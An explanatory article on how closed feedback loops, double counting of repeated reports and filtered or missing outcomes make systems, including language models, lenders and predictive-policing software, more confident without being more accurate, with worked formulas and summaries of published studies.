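# Closed feedback loops that make a system more confident and less accurate

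## What the loop is and how confidence differs from accuracy

In a closed feedback loop, a system's outputs return to it as evidence or training data, with little or no outside check on whether they are correct. This can make the system more confident in its answers while more of them are wrong. The system may be a language model, a website that recommends videos, or a group of people who mostly hear from one another.

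For example, a language model might answer questions about history while a program saves each answer to a database as a fact. A second program deletes records from other sources that disagree with the saved answers, and engineers train the model every month on what remains. If a bridge opened in 1932 but the model answers 1931, with probability 0.6, the first program saves 1931. The second program then deletes a newspaper report with the correct date and keeps a web page that copied the model's answer. After training, the model assigns 1931 a probability of perhaps 0.8, and the next month's cycle starts from that higher probability.

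The loop has four parts: the system (the model), its outputs (the dates), the path that returns those outputs to the system (the database and the monthly training), and the filter on other inputs (the program that deletes conflicting records). Other loops have the same parts in a different form. The return path may run through a search engine or other people's writing. The filter can be a lender's decision to turn an applicant away, since the lender then never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

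An outside check adds information about correctness that the system neither produced nor selected. For the bridge, someone could look up the opening date in the city archive. The archive's date depends on when the bridge opened, whereas the filter keeps only records that agree with 1931, whether or not 1931 is right. In programming and mathematics, a machine can do the checking. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of compilers and proof checkers, whose verdicts do not depend on the model's internal state and do not become less reliable as the model improves.

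### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Confidence is the probability that a system gives to its own answer. Researchers measure a language model's confidence by reading off the probability it assigns to the words of the answer, asking it to state a percentage, or drawing many answers to one question and counting how many agree.

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence each and six are right. Its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Such gaps are common, though usually smaller. The language models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. As the questions got harder, their confidence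 fell less than their accuracy did.

Most questions do not come at a single confidence level, so researchers sort the answers into bins and average the gaps. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_k$ is the set of answers in bin $k$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. A common choice is ten bins, each 0.1 wide. In the example all ten answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.3, the same as the plain gap. Because the formula takes absolute values, an underconfident model scores as badly as one that is overconfident by the same amount.

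A model that is well calibrated on average can still be poorly calibrated on some topics. One model in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 across all its Portuguese test items but 0.312 on the items about dates and times.

### Discrimination, and what rescaling can repair

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes it as the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than random.

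Calibration and discrimination come apart easily. Here are three invented sets of ten answers, each with six right, a mean confidence of 0.9 and therefore the same overall gap of 0.3:

| Confidence given | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to every answer | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 to right answers, 0.825 to wrong ones | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.85 to right answers, 0.975 to wrong ones | 0.48 | 0 |

Rescaling the confidence values in each set without changing their order can lower the ECE but cannot change the AUROC, which depends only on order. In the uniform set, changing every 0.9 to 0.6 brings the ECE to zero, but the confidence still doesn't indicate which six answers are right. In the second row, changing 0.95 to 1 and 0.825 to 0 makes the confidence match correctness perfectly, because the right answers already ranked above the wrong ones. In the last row, changing the values to 0.61 for right answers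 and 0.62 for wrong ones lowers the ECE to about 0.01, but every wrong answer still ranks above every right one.

In practice the commonest rescaling is temperature scaling. A language model computes a score $z_i$ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher $T$ flattens the probabilities but leaves the top option on top, so the answers stay as they were and only the confidence moves. One fits $T$ on questions with known answers. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, started from a small model that answered 57.3% of 600 multiple-choice questions correctly with a mean confidence of 0.963. Its ECE was 0.391. A temperature of about 10.5, which they fitted on half of the questions, brought the ECE on the other half down to 0.074.

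Changing the temperature can alter AUROC when questions have more than two options, though the effect seems to be small. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats AUROC as invariant to temperature, which is true for questions with two options. With more options, the order of confidence across questions can shift. Suppose one question has options at 0.95 and 0.05, and another has options at 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. At $T = 1$ the second question's top answer has higher confidence, but at $T = 3$ the first question's top answer is at about 0.73 and the second's is at about 0.60. When Sumit and colleagues recomputed AUROC after recalibrating, it went from 0.704 to 0.699 for one version of their model and from 0.742 to 0.750 for another. Rescaling therefore cannot be relied on to repair discrimination, even if it sometimes changes it slightly.

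Entropy measures something else again: how spread out a probability distribution is. For options with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

in units called nats. Four options at 0.25 each have an entropy of 1.39 nats, and four options at 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have 0.17. Entropy falls as a system becomes surer. It involves no correct answer, so anyone can compute it without labels, and for the same reason a low value is no sign that the system is right.

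### Four outcomes

With these measures in hand, at least four things that a closed loop can do need keeping apart.

Confidence can rise while accuracy falls. He and colleagues produced this harmful case by rewarding a small model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy on test problems at first rose as fast as it did under training with the correct answers, then fell while the reward for agreement kept rising.

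Confidence can also go up while accuracy stays flat. Sumit and colleagues had their model answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. On a separate multiple-choice test, accuracy went from 0.573 to 0.567 and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, both within noise. But the model, which was calibrated at the start, ended with a mean confidence 0.049 above its accuracy. An accuracy benchmark would have shown almost no change, even though accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800 in the most confident fifth of answers, which users would be most likely to trust. The experiment used one small model and one test set, so the effects may differ in size for other models and tests.

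A loss of variety in a model's outputs is distinct from a loss of accuracy or a rise in confidence on every task. In the same five-round loop, the model's entropy on the answers it wrote for its own training fell by 60% in four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats, while its accuracy barely changed. When the researchers altered the training to keep this entropy level, the model's confidence on the multiple-choice test still changed, ending 0.073 below its accuracy (a single run, so weak evidence on its own). Variety also does not guarantee good learning. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Llama models kept more varied outputs throughout training than Qwen models but improved less on new problems. Over many generations of training on generated data, a loss of variety can grow into model collapse, in which rare content disappears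 first and quality later.

Confidence and accuracy can also rise together. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) discusses a mathematics model that learned from its own majority answers, with no answer key. When the model answered each problem in a standard test 64 times, its most frequent answer was right on 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that self-training can only entrench errors.

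Confidence may outrun accuracy even when accuracy is improving. This can happen in ordinary instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, though it is not a closed loop because people supply much of the guidance. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.131, so the models' confidence became less trustworthy even as their answers improved.

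### Why feedback alone does not settle the outcome

The same loop can help one model and harm another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models of similar size answer exam questions, then repeatedly criticise and revise their answers. With the plainest prompts, Llama 2 became less accurate over successive rounds. The other model, which had been trained for step-by-step reasoning, became slightly less accurate and then improved. Its confidence was poorly calibrated from the start and stayed that way, so a gain in accuracy does not always improve calibration.

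The presence of feedback therefore predicts rather little without knowing the state of the system when the loop closed. For He and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the model's initial confidence tracks correctness, because training on its own preferences amplifies them either way (an effect known as sharpening). Wilson and colleagues emphasize how errors relate to one another. In their account, mistakes specific to single questions tend to cancel out when the model learns from many questions at once, while a misconception shared across many questions pushes every update in the same wrong direction. I think the two views are only partly compatible, since on the second view a model can improve on a question where its preferred answer is wrong by learning from all the other questions.

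### What misplaced confidence does to decisions

High confidence also changes how much a correction can achieve. Suppose a system has chosen the wrong one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time names the other. By Bayes' rule, a system with confidence $c$ in its choice should move to

$$\frac{0.3\,c}{0.3\,c + 0.7\,(1-c)}.$$

Suppose a system has chosen one of two answers, and a source that is right 70% of the time advises it to switch. If the system's confidence in its answer starts at 0.6, the advice should lower it to 0.39, and the system should switch. If its confidence starts at 0.99, the same advice lowers it only to 0.98, and the system keeps its answer. The system updates correctly in both cases, but the starting confidence of 0.99 is too high.

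Language models show something like this. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models about the latitudes of cities and then presented advice from a fictitious second model. The models changed their answers less often when their initial confidence was higher. Opposing advice changed the answer 85.0% of the time when the prompt hid the model's earlier answer, and 39.2% of the time when the prompt displayed it. But opposing advice shifted the main model's confidence more than Bayes' rule allows, by a factor of about 2.6 when the earlier answer was hidden. A confident system therefore does not necessarily ignore all contradiction.

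This matters for AI alignment because human overseers check the answers that a model marks as doubtful and let the rest through. If a model has become confident in its errors, overseers will miss them, and contrary evidence will have too little effect on the model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used the model's confidence to decide which cases should go to human reviewers. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain their study was too small to confirm. On the tasks that involved detecting deception, the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level.

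## Counting one's own outputs as new evidence

A closed loop can make a system overconfident without retraining it. This happens if the system receives its own earlier output, or someone's repetition of it, and counts it as a new observation. This mistake is called double counting.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers start out equally likely, and a source that is right 65% of the time. One report of "yes" makes the odds 0.65 to 0.35, or 1.86 to 1. A second report of the same reliability, with errors independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 1.86 again. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, multiplication becomes addition, so $k$ independent reports that agree give

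$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,\ln\frac{r}{1-r},$$

where $r$ is the reliability of each report and $p$ is the confidence they justify. At $r = 0.65$ each report adds 0.619. One report supports 65% confidence, three support 86.5% and six support 97.6%. But if the six consist of one observation and five repetitions of it, the right value of $k$ is 1 and the right confidence is still 65%.

So far the echoes have harmed only calibration, because the system would give the same answer without them. They harm accuracy when more evidence arrives. A belief that rests on one report returns to even odds after one independent contrary report and is overturned by two. If echoes have given that belief the weight of six reports, overturning it takes seven independent contrary reports.

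Suppose six more independent reports come in, each right 65% of the time. A reasoner who weights all seven reports equally follows the majority, is right 80% of the time and has a mean confidence of 80%. If a system has counted the first report six times, the six new reports can at most tie with it. If the system keeps its original answer in a tie, it is right 65% of the time, the same as without the new reports, but its mean confidence is 94%.

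### What partly dependent reports are worth

Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Two newspapers may interview different witnesses but rely on the same police statement. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula for such cases that they credit to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. If $k$ numerical estimates have normally distributed errors with the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, they are worth

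$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. The formula follows from the variance of an average. With error variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/k$, while the average of $k$ correlated ones has variance $\sigma^2[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$. As $k$ grows, $k_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones and a thousand are worth just under 2.

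Yes-or-no reports follow a slightly different curve. Shao and colleagues calculated it exactly for three agreeing reports from one source, each with a reliability of 0.65:

| Correlation between reports | Worth by the formula | Exact worth for yes-or-no reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same reasoning limits what anyone can conclude when several language models agree. Shao and colleagues cite *Correlated errors in large language models*, a 2025 conference paper by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, for the finding that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their architectures and providers differ. If, for illustration, the correlation were 0.5, five agreeing models would be worth about 1.7 independent ones, and twenty would be worth about 1.9. These figures are a rough guide because models' answers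 to multiple-choice questions don't have normally distributed errors.

It also matters whether the errors land on the same wrong answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, use the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator that reports 137. By Bayes' rule the report should multiply the odds of 137 against 127 by

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)\,\nu},$$

where $\nu$ is the share of the calculator's errors that would produce 137 when the truth is 127. If $r$ is 0.65 and the errors spread evenly over nine wrong values, the multiplier is 16.7. If the calculator always makes this one mistake, the multiplier is only 1.86. A model that assumes scattered errors will therefore give far too much weight to a confirmation from a source with the same blind spot.

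In more than ten million trials on twelve models, Kawada and Kellis found that models more readily adopted errors they were already prone to than unfamiliar ones. These familiar errors also lowered performance more steeply than random errors at the same rate. However, the models did not count their initial opinions twice. On arithmetic problems, they gave those opinions 0.20 to 0.65 times the weight that Bayes' rule requires, so they deferred too much to the outside answer.

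### Data incest and persuasion bias

Engineers studying sensor networks encountered double counting well before language models existed. When sensors share estimates, one can receive its own estimate back as part of a neighbour's and treat it as confirmation. Engineers call this data incest. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) applies the term to online reviews. A diner gives a restaurant a poor rating. A second diner reads it and, influenced by it, also rates the restaurant poorly. The first diner sees the second rating, feels confirmed and posts another poor one.

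In log-odds, let the first diner's meal contribute $\lambda_1$ and the second diner's meal $\lambda_2$. After reading the first review, the second diner has a belief of $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$. If the first diner adds that to her own $\lambda_1$, she gets $2\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, which counts her meal twice. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, give a way to remove the extra $\lambda_1$ when the website knows who read whose reviews. The website can calculate a weight for each earlier belief from that information alone. Here the weights are 0 for the first diner's old belief and 1 for the second diner's, which leaves $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$.

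Exact removal sometimes fails even with a complete map. Suppose two diners each read the first review, and a fourth person sees only the two diners' ratings. The diners' beliefs are $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ and $\lambda_1 + \lambda_3$, so the fourth person needs to subtract $\lambda_1$ once but cannot know its value. A reader of two articles based on a third, unseen article has the same problem.

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles also looked for data incest in an experiment with 36 students. Working in pairs, the students judged which of two arrays of circles had the larger average diameter, and each saw the partner's last answer before answering again. In 79% of 1,658 trials, one student's answer could have influenced the partner's and then come back as apparent confirmation. In 21% of trials, this pattern occurred and at least one student changed an answer. The experiment did not record what the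 students privately perceived, so it cannot show how often double counting changed a decision.

The same fault appears in belief propagation, an algorithm that engineers use in computer vision and error-correcting codes to calculate probabilities over a network of linked variables. The algorithm repeatedly passes messages between neighbouring variables, each summarising the evidence received. If the network has no loops, each piece of evidence reaches a variable by a single route and the result is exact. In a network with loops, a message can return to where it began and enter the calculation again, so the result is only approximate. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy compare this problem to data incest.

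In economics, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel described a human version in *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (2003). They call people's failure to allow for repetition in what they hear "persuasion bias". In their model, a person's influence on a group depends on how well connected they are as well as how good their information is. Suppose three people have equally good information. One talks to both of the others, who never talk to each other, and in each round everyone adopts the average of their own opinion and the opinions they hear. The three end up agreeing, but the middle person's initial opinion has a weight of 3/7 in the final opinion instead of 1/3.

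### Combining reports when the dependence is unknown

If nobody knows how reports depend on one another, a cautious remedy is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997. Take two estimates of one quantity and let $a$ and $b$ be their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the error variance. With independent errors the precisions add, to $a + b$. Covariance intersection instead uses

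$$c = \omega a + (1-\omega)b, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1,$$

so the combined precision never exceeds that of the better estimate. Merging an estimate with a copy of itself changes nothing, however often it happens. As long as neither estimate overstated its precision at the start, the combination doesn't either, whatever the correlation. When the quantity has several components, the precisions become matrices and merging can still help. For example, one sensor may be accurate from north to south and another from east to west.

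For probabilities, the counterpart is to average log-odds instead of adding them. Six reports with log-odds of 0.619 then average to 0.619, or 65% confidence, which is correct if all six are copies of one report. If they are independent, the correct confidence is 98%, so averaging prevents double counting but discards a good deal of real evidence.

### Duplicated news

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-identical article at another outlet. They then tested whether language models treat such copies as confirmation. The claims were about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to rely on. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true.

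| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

Three copies of a report had a much larger effect than one on Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two smaller models. The increases for the Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash was already near the maximum. All four accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones.

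Ten copies persuaded the smaller models less often than three did, so the models weren't simply adding up reports. The outlets' names also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most strongly to the note about a shared source, but it overcorrected and rejected every claim, including the true ones. Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than one, so its acceptance rate should have returned to about 0.64.

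Metales and colleagues had more success removing copies before a model saw them. In their simulated news stream, one model judged claims and a small student model trained on those the judge accepted. Showing the judge only one report from each group of detected copies reduced the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the judge. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 percentage points on average.

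With phi4 as the judge, the share of lies about invented people that the student absorbed fell from 83% to 51%. Most of the harm from repetition occurred at the judging stage. When the student trained on everything, without a judge, it absorbed 86% of these lies from repeated copies and 83% from a single exposure.

The remedy depends on finding the copies. The text-matching detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that phi4 had reworded. A detector that checked how many names, figures and quotations were new caught 91% of those rewrites, but only 17% of naturally occurring pairs of articles in which journalists had drawn on the same source. Neither method can detect when outlets agree on a lie and write it up separately.

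### Training models to use provenance

Provenance, the record of which observation a report comes from, would solve the problem if models used it properly. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to use it properly.

One of their prompts asks whether a valve is open and gives a prior probability of 65% that it is. Ava, who has made eight correct measurements and two incorrect ones, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats the result without taking a measurement. With a uniform prior on Ava's reliability, her record gives an expected reliability of 75%, so her report raises the probability that the valve is open to 85%. Cleo's report adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 85%. Counting it as a second, equally reliable measurement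 would raise the probability to 94%.

The researchers trained one version of each model to match the correct probabilities on a set of such prompts. They trained the other version the same way, but added penalties for changing its answer when a report only relayed old evidence, and for changing it by the wrong amount when the evidence was new. They then tested both versions on chains of eight relays, each quoting the model's own previous score.

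After eight relays, the log-odds had moved by an average of 1.01 in Qwen and 1.11 in Phi without provenance training, and by 0.09 and 0.12 with it. An upward move of 1.01 would raise a belief from 85% to 94%, and one of 0.09 would raise it to 86%. These averages ignore direction, so they measure instability and do not show that confidence in every belief rose.

A model could achieve low drift by ignoring all new reports. To test for this, the researchers compared pairs of reports with the same author and the same result, one a relay and the other a new measurement. They measured how far the model separated the two as a fraction of the correct separation. Before provenance training, the fraction was only 0.03 in Qwen and 0.07 in Phi, so the models barely distinguished a copy from a new observation even though the prompt identified which was which. After training, the fractions rose to 0.78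 and 0.77.

Huang and colleagues also simulated a closed loop. In each of three rounds, the model received its own answer back as a report, followed by repetitions from one to three simulated people. The number of repeaters grew with the model's confidence and with a trust score, which also rose when the model was confident. The drift, averaged over three training runs, was 1.33 in Qwen and 1.10 in Phi without provenance training, and 0.38 and 0.10 with it. Part of the improvement came from the trained models attracting fewer repetitions. Real people may behave differently.

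Every prompt stated the provenance correctly, but documents outside the laboratory often omit it. Provenance training also helped little when priors and track records fell outside the training range, reducing the error in responding to new evidence by only 11% in Qwen and 14% in Phi.

### When counting each source once does harm

An alternative to training a model is to instruct it to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 puzzles with an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. In each puzzle, two sources issued three reports apiece about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between reports from the same source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt explained how the reports were generated, so each puzzle had an exact correct probability.

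If the correlation is 1, a source's later reports are copies of its first, and the instruction to count each source once is exactly right. At a correlation of 0, its three reports have the same label but independent errors, as if three laboratories had each tested the same blood sample. If the prior is even and all six reports from the two sources agree, the correct confidence is then 98%, but counting each source once leaves only two reports and gives 78%.

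Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probabilities. With it, they followed the rule in every puzzle and became less accurate whenever the correlation was below 1. At a correlation of 0, their mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount. It gave three perfectly correlated reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones, when they were worth only 1. The instruction reduced its squared error by 0.030 when the reports were copies and increased it by the same amount when they were independent. GPT-6 Luna usually stayed too close to the prior. At a correlation of 0, its squared error fell by 0.014 with the instruction, although it matched the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 puzzles, and in nearly all of those 165 the rule's answer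 equalled the prior. Whether a model follows the instruction therefore doesn't reliably show whether the instruction helps it.

A more careful note explained that copies add nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and that the amount depends on how the reports arose. This note did almost no harm to any of these four models, but when the reports were copies, it helped Haiku much less than the blunt instruction did.

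Even the strongest models relied on knowing the degree of dependence. In a follow-up on 998 puzzles, the researchers replaced the exact figures for dependence with verbal descriptions. Opus then came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 319 puzzles and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 with the exact figures. For ordinary use, where the dependence is usually unknown, Shao and colleagues recommend testing a model with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, and keeping the instruction only if it makes the probabilities more accurate.

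## Discarding or never seeing outcomes that contradict the belief

Double counting exaggerates the evidence for a belief. A closed loop can also leave out the evidence against it. Someone may discard contrary outcomes or misread them as support, or the outcomes may never exist because the system did not act on the cases that would have produced them.

### Discarding contrary outcomes

Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and 600 are right. A program logs all 600 successes but only a fifth of the 400 failures, which is 80. The log then shows 600 right out of 680, or 88%. In general, if $a$ is the true accuracy and $q$ is the share of contrary outcomes that the filter keeps, the apparent accuracy is

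$$\frac{a}{a + q(1-a)}.$$

The filter keeps only a fifth of the failures, so it makes the odds of being right look five times better, whatever the true accuracy. Here, the odds appear to be 7.5 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. With the same filter, a forecaster who is right only 30% of the time would appear to be right 68% of the time.

A longer log makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. With 680 records, the usual 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. With 68,000, it is about 0.24, but the estimate still settles on 88% instead of the true 60%.

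If the forecaster bases her confidence on the log, she becomes overconfident by 28 points while her accuracy stays the same. Accuracy falls once people use the log to choose between methods. A rival method that is right 70% of the time and has a complete log will look worse than hers. Engineers who filter a model's training data for agreement with its earlier answers create the same kind of log.

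### Misreading contrary signals as support

People also misread contrary evidence as favourable. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) describes a 1983 experiment in which Darley and Gross asked 70 undergraduates to judge a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Some saw her playing in a prosperous neighbourhood and others in a poor one, and their average estimates were 4.29 and 3.90 school grades. Among students who also watched an identical video of her answering questions, with mixed success, the averages were 4.67 and 3.71, a gap more than twice as large.

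Rabin and Schrag built a model of this bias. A teacher wants to know which of two pupils is more able, and at first considers both equally likely. Each piece of schoolwork points to the abler pupil with probability $\theta$, which is above one half. Once the teacher leans towards one pupil, there is a probability $q$ that she misreads work favouring the other as support for her view. She always reads supportive work correctly. She doesn't know she misreads anything, so she updates by Bayes' rule as if every reading were right.

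Now suppose she leans the wrong way. A share $1-\theta$ of the work really does support her mistake. The remaining share, $\theta$, contradicts it, but she misreads a fraction $q$ of that. She therefore perceives support with probability

$$(1-\theta) + q\theta.$$

Her wrong belief strengthens on average when this exceeds one half, which happens when

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}.$$

At $\theta = 0.6$ the threshold is one in six. At $\theta = 0.9$, where the evidence is clearer, she has to misread more than 44% of contrary work before the same thing happens.

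Above the threshold, more data strengthens a wrong belief on average. At $\theta = 0.6$ and $q = 0.25$, a teacher with the wrong belief sees support for it 55% of the time. She therefore counts an average of ten more confirmations than contradictions per hundred pieces of work, and each extra confirmation multiplies her odds in favor of the belief by 1.5. A run of contrary work can still bring her back to even odds, where she reads correctly again. The chance that this ever happens is 82% if her wrong belief is ahead by one signal, but only 13% if it is ahead by ten.

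Rabin and Schrag calculated how often the teacher ends up almost certain of the wrong answer after unlimited evidence:

| Share of contrary signals misread | $\theta = 0.6$ | $\theta = 0.667$ | $\theta = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.33 | 26% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 24% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 31% | 22% |

A teacher who stopped after one piece of work at $\theta = 0.6$ would be right 60% of the time and 60% confident. With unlimited work and $q = 0.75$, she would be almost certain but still right only 62% of the time.

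Overlooking contrary evidence has the same kind of effect as misreading it, as Rabin and Schrag note, but a larger share has to be overlooked. If the teacher ignores a fraction $q$ of contrary work instead of misreading it, the threshold for $q$ is $2 - 1/\theta$, or one in three at $\theta = 0.6$. This is double the threshold for misreading, because ignoring a signal only removes it from one side, while misreading also adds it to the other.

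The bias does not always make people overconfident. A teacher who has just changed her mind is probably underconfident, since until recently she was misreading the evidence for her new view. The model keeps $q$ constant, although a person might well misread more as her conviction grows. Rabin and Schrag expected their main results to hold if $q$ varied this way, but did not prove it.

### Outcomes that never arrive

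A lender who turns an applicant away never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. The known outcomes come only from the applicants the lender approved or the defendants the judge released, and neither group is a random sample.

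A system that stops collecting outcomes when its estimate is too low can correct undue optimism but not undue pessimism. Suppose a lender serves only groups whose estimated repayment rate is at least 80%. Applicants with short credit histories in fact repay 90% of the time. The lender tries ten loans to such applicants and three default. The chance of three or more defaults was about 7%. The estimate is now 70%, so the lender stops, and no later loan can correct the mistake. If all ten had repaid, the estimate of 100% would also have been wrong, but the lender would have kept lending and the estimate would have fallen towards 90%.

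The loan book does not reveal these mistakes, because it contains no loans to the people the lender wrongly rejected. Doctors have known a version of this problem, called verification bias, since at least the 1980s. If only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease, estimates of how well a cheaper test works can be wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms, connects the two problems. A recommender's records have the same gap, because users cannot click on videos it did not show them.

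### Predictive policing

The lender's wrong estimate stays the same, but in predictive policing the error can grow, because the police keep collecting data, and they collect more of it in the places they already suspect. Officers are sent out based on the software's analysis of past crime records, and what they find is added to those records.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models crime records as an urn of balls, red for crimes in region A and black for crimes in region B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send their one officer to the matching region. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of that colour.

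Most of the assumptions favor the software. An officer finds crime at the region's true rate, with no bias in what he notices or records. The aim is to match each region's share of police to its share of crime. But in the simplest version, all new records come from the officer, so a region he doesn't visit adds none.

If both regions have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value with distribution $\text{Beta}(n_r, n_b)$, where $n_r$ and $n_b$ are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Once the urn holds thousands of balls, another day's record barely changes the proportions, so the estimate looks well supported even though early luck determined it.

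If the rates differ at all, the region with more crime eventually gets almost all the visits. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. If he visits both equally often, he finds 11 crimes in B for every 10 in A. The system then sends him to B slightly more often, which raises B's share of the crimes he finds, and the cycle repeats. The system ranks the two regions correctly, but B's share of the visits approaches 100% when it has only 52% of the crime.

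Residents can report a crime no matter where the officer is, so their reports weaken the loop, but they do not remove it. If reports and the officer's discoveries have equal weight, and the rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives B 73% of the police instead of the correct 67%.

To correct the records, the police can discard some of the crimes the officer discovers. If he goes to area A 90% of the time and area B 10%, they drop 90% of the crimes he finds in A and 10% of those he finds in B. The records then grow in proportion to $0.9 \times 0.1 \times \lambda_A$ for A and $0.1 \times 0.9 \times \lambda_B$ for B, where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates. Both multipliers equal 0.09, so the difference in growth depends only on the crime rates. The police don't need to discard any residents' reports, because those don't depend on where the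 officer went.

Ensign and colleagues tested this in simulations based on historical records and estimated drug use in Oakland, California. For the two regions with the most recorded incidents, the correct split would send 56.7% of officers to the first. Using only the incidents officers discovered, the uncorrected urn converged to sending every officer to the first region, while the corrected urn approached the correct 56.7%.

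Ensign and colleagues also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes with aftershocks. Its uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs and did not converge to the true rates. With the correction, they still fluctuated, but around the right ratio. The researchers generated the crimes themselves, so the test shows that the correction works when officers find crime at its true rate. They warn that it may fail if officers record a larger share of the crime in one neighbourhood than in another.

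### When weighting can undo the filter

The policing correction is a version of a general method from survey statistics, Horvitz–Thompson estimation. If case $i$ had a known probability $e_i$ of entering the records, each recorded case gets a weight of $1/e_i$. The share of cases with some outcome is then

$$\frac{\sum_i y_i/e_i}{\sum_i 1/e_i},$$

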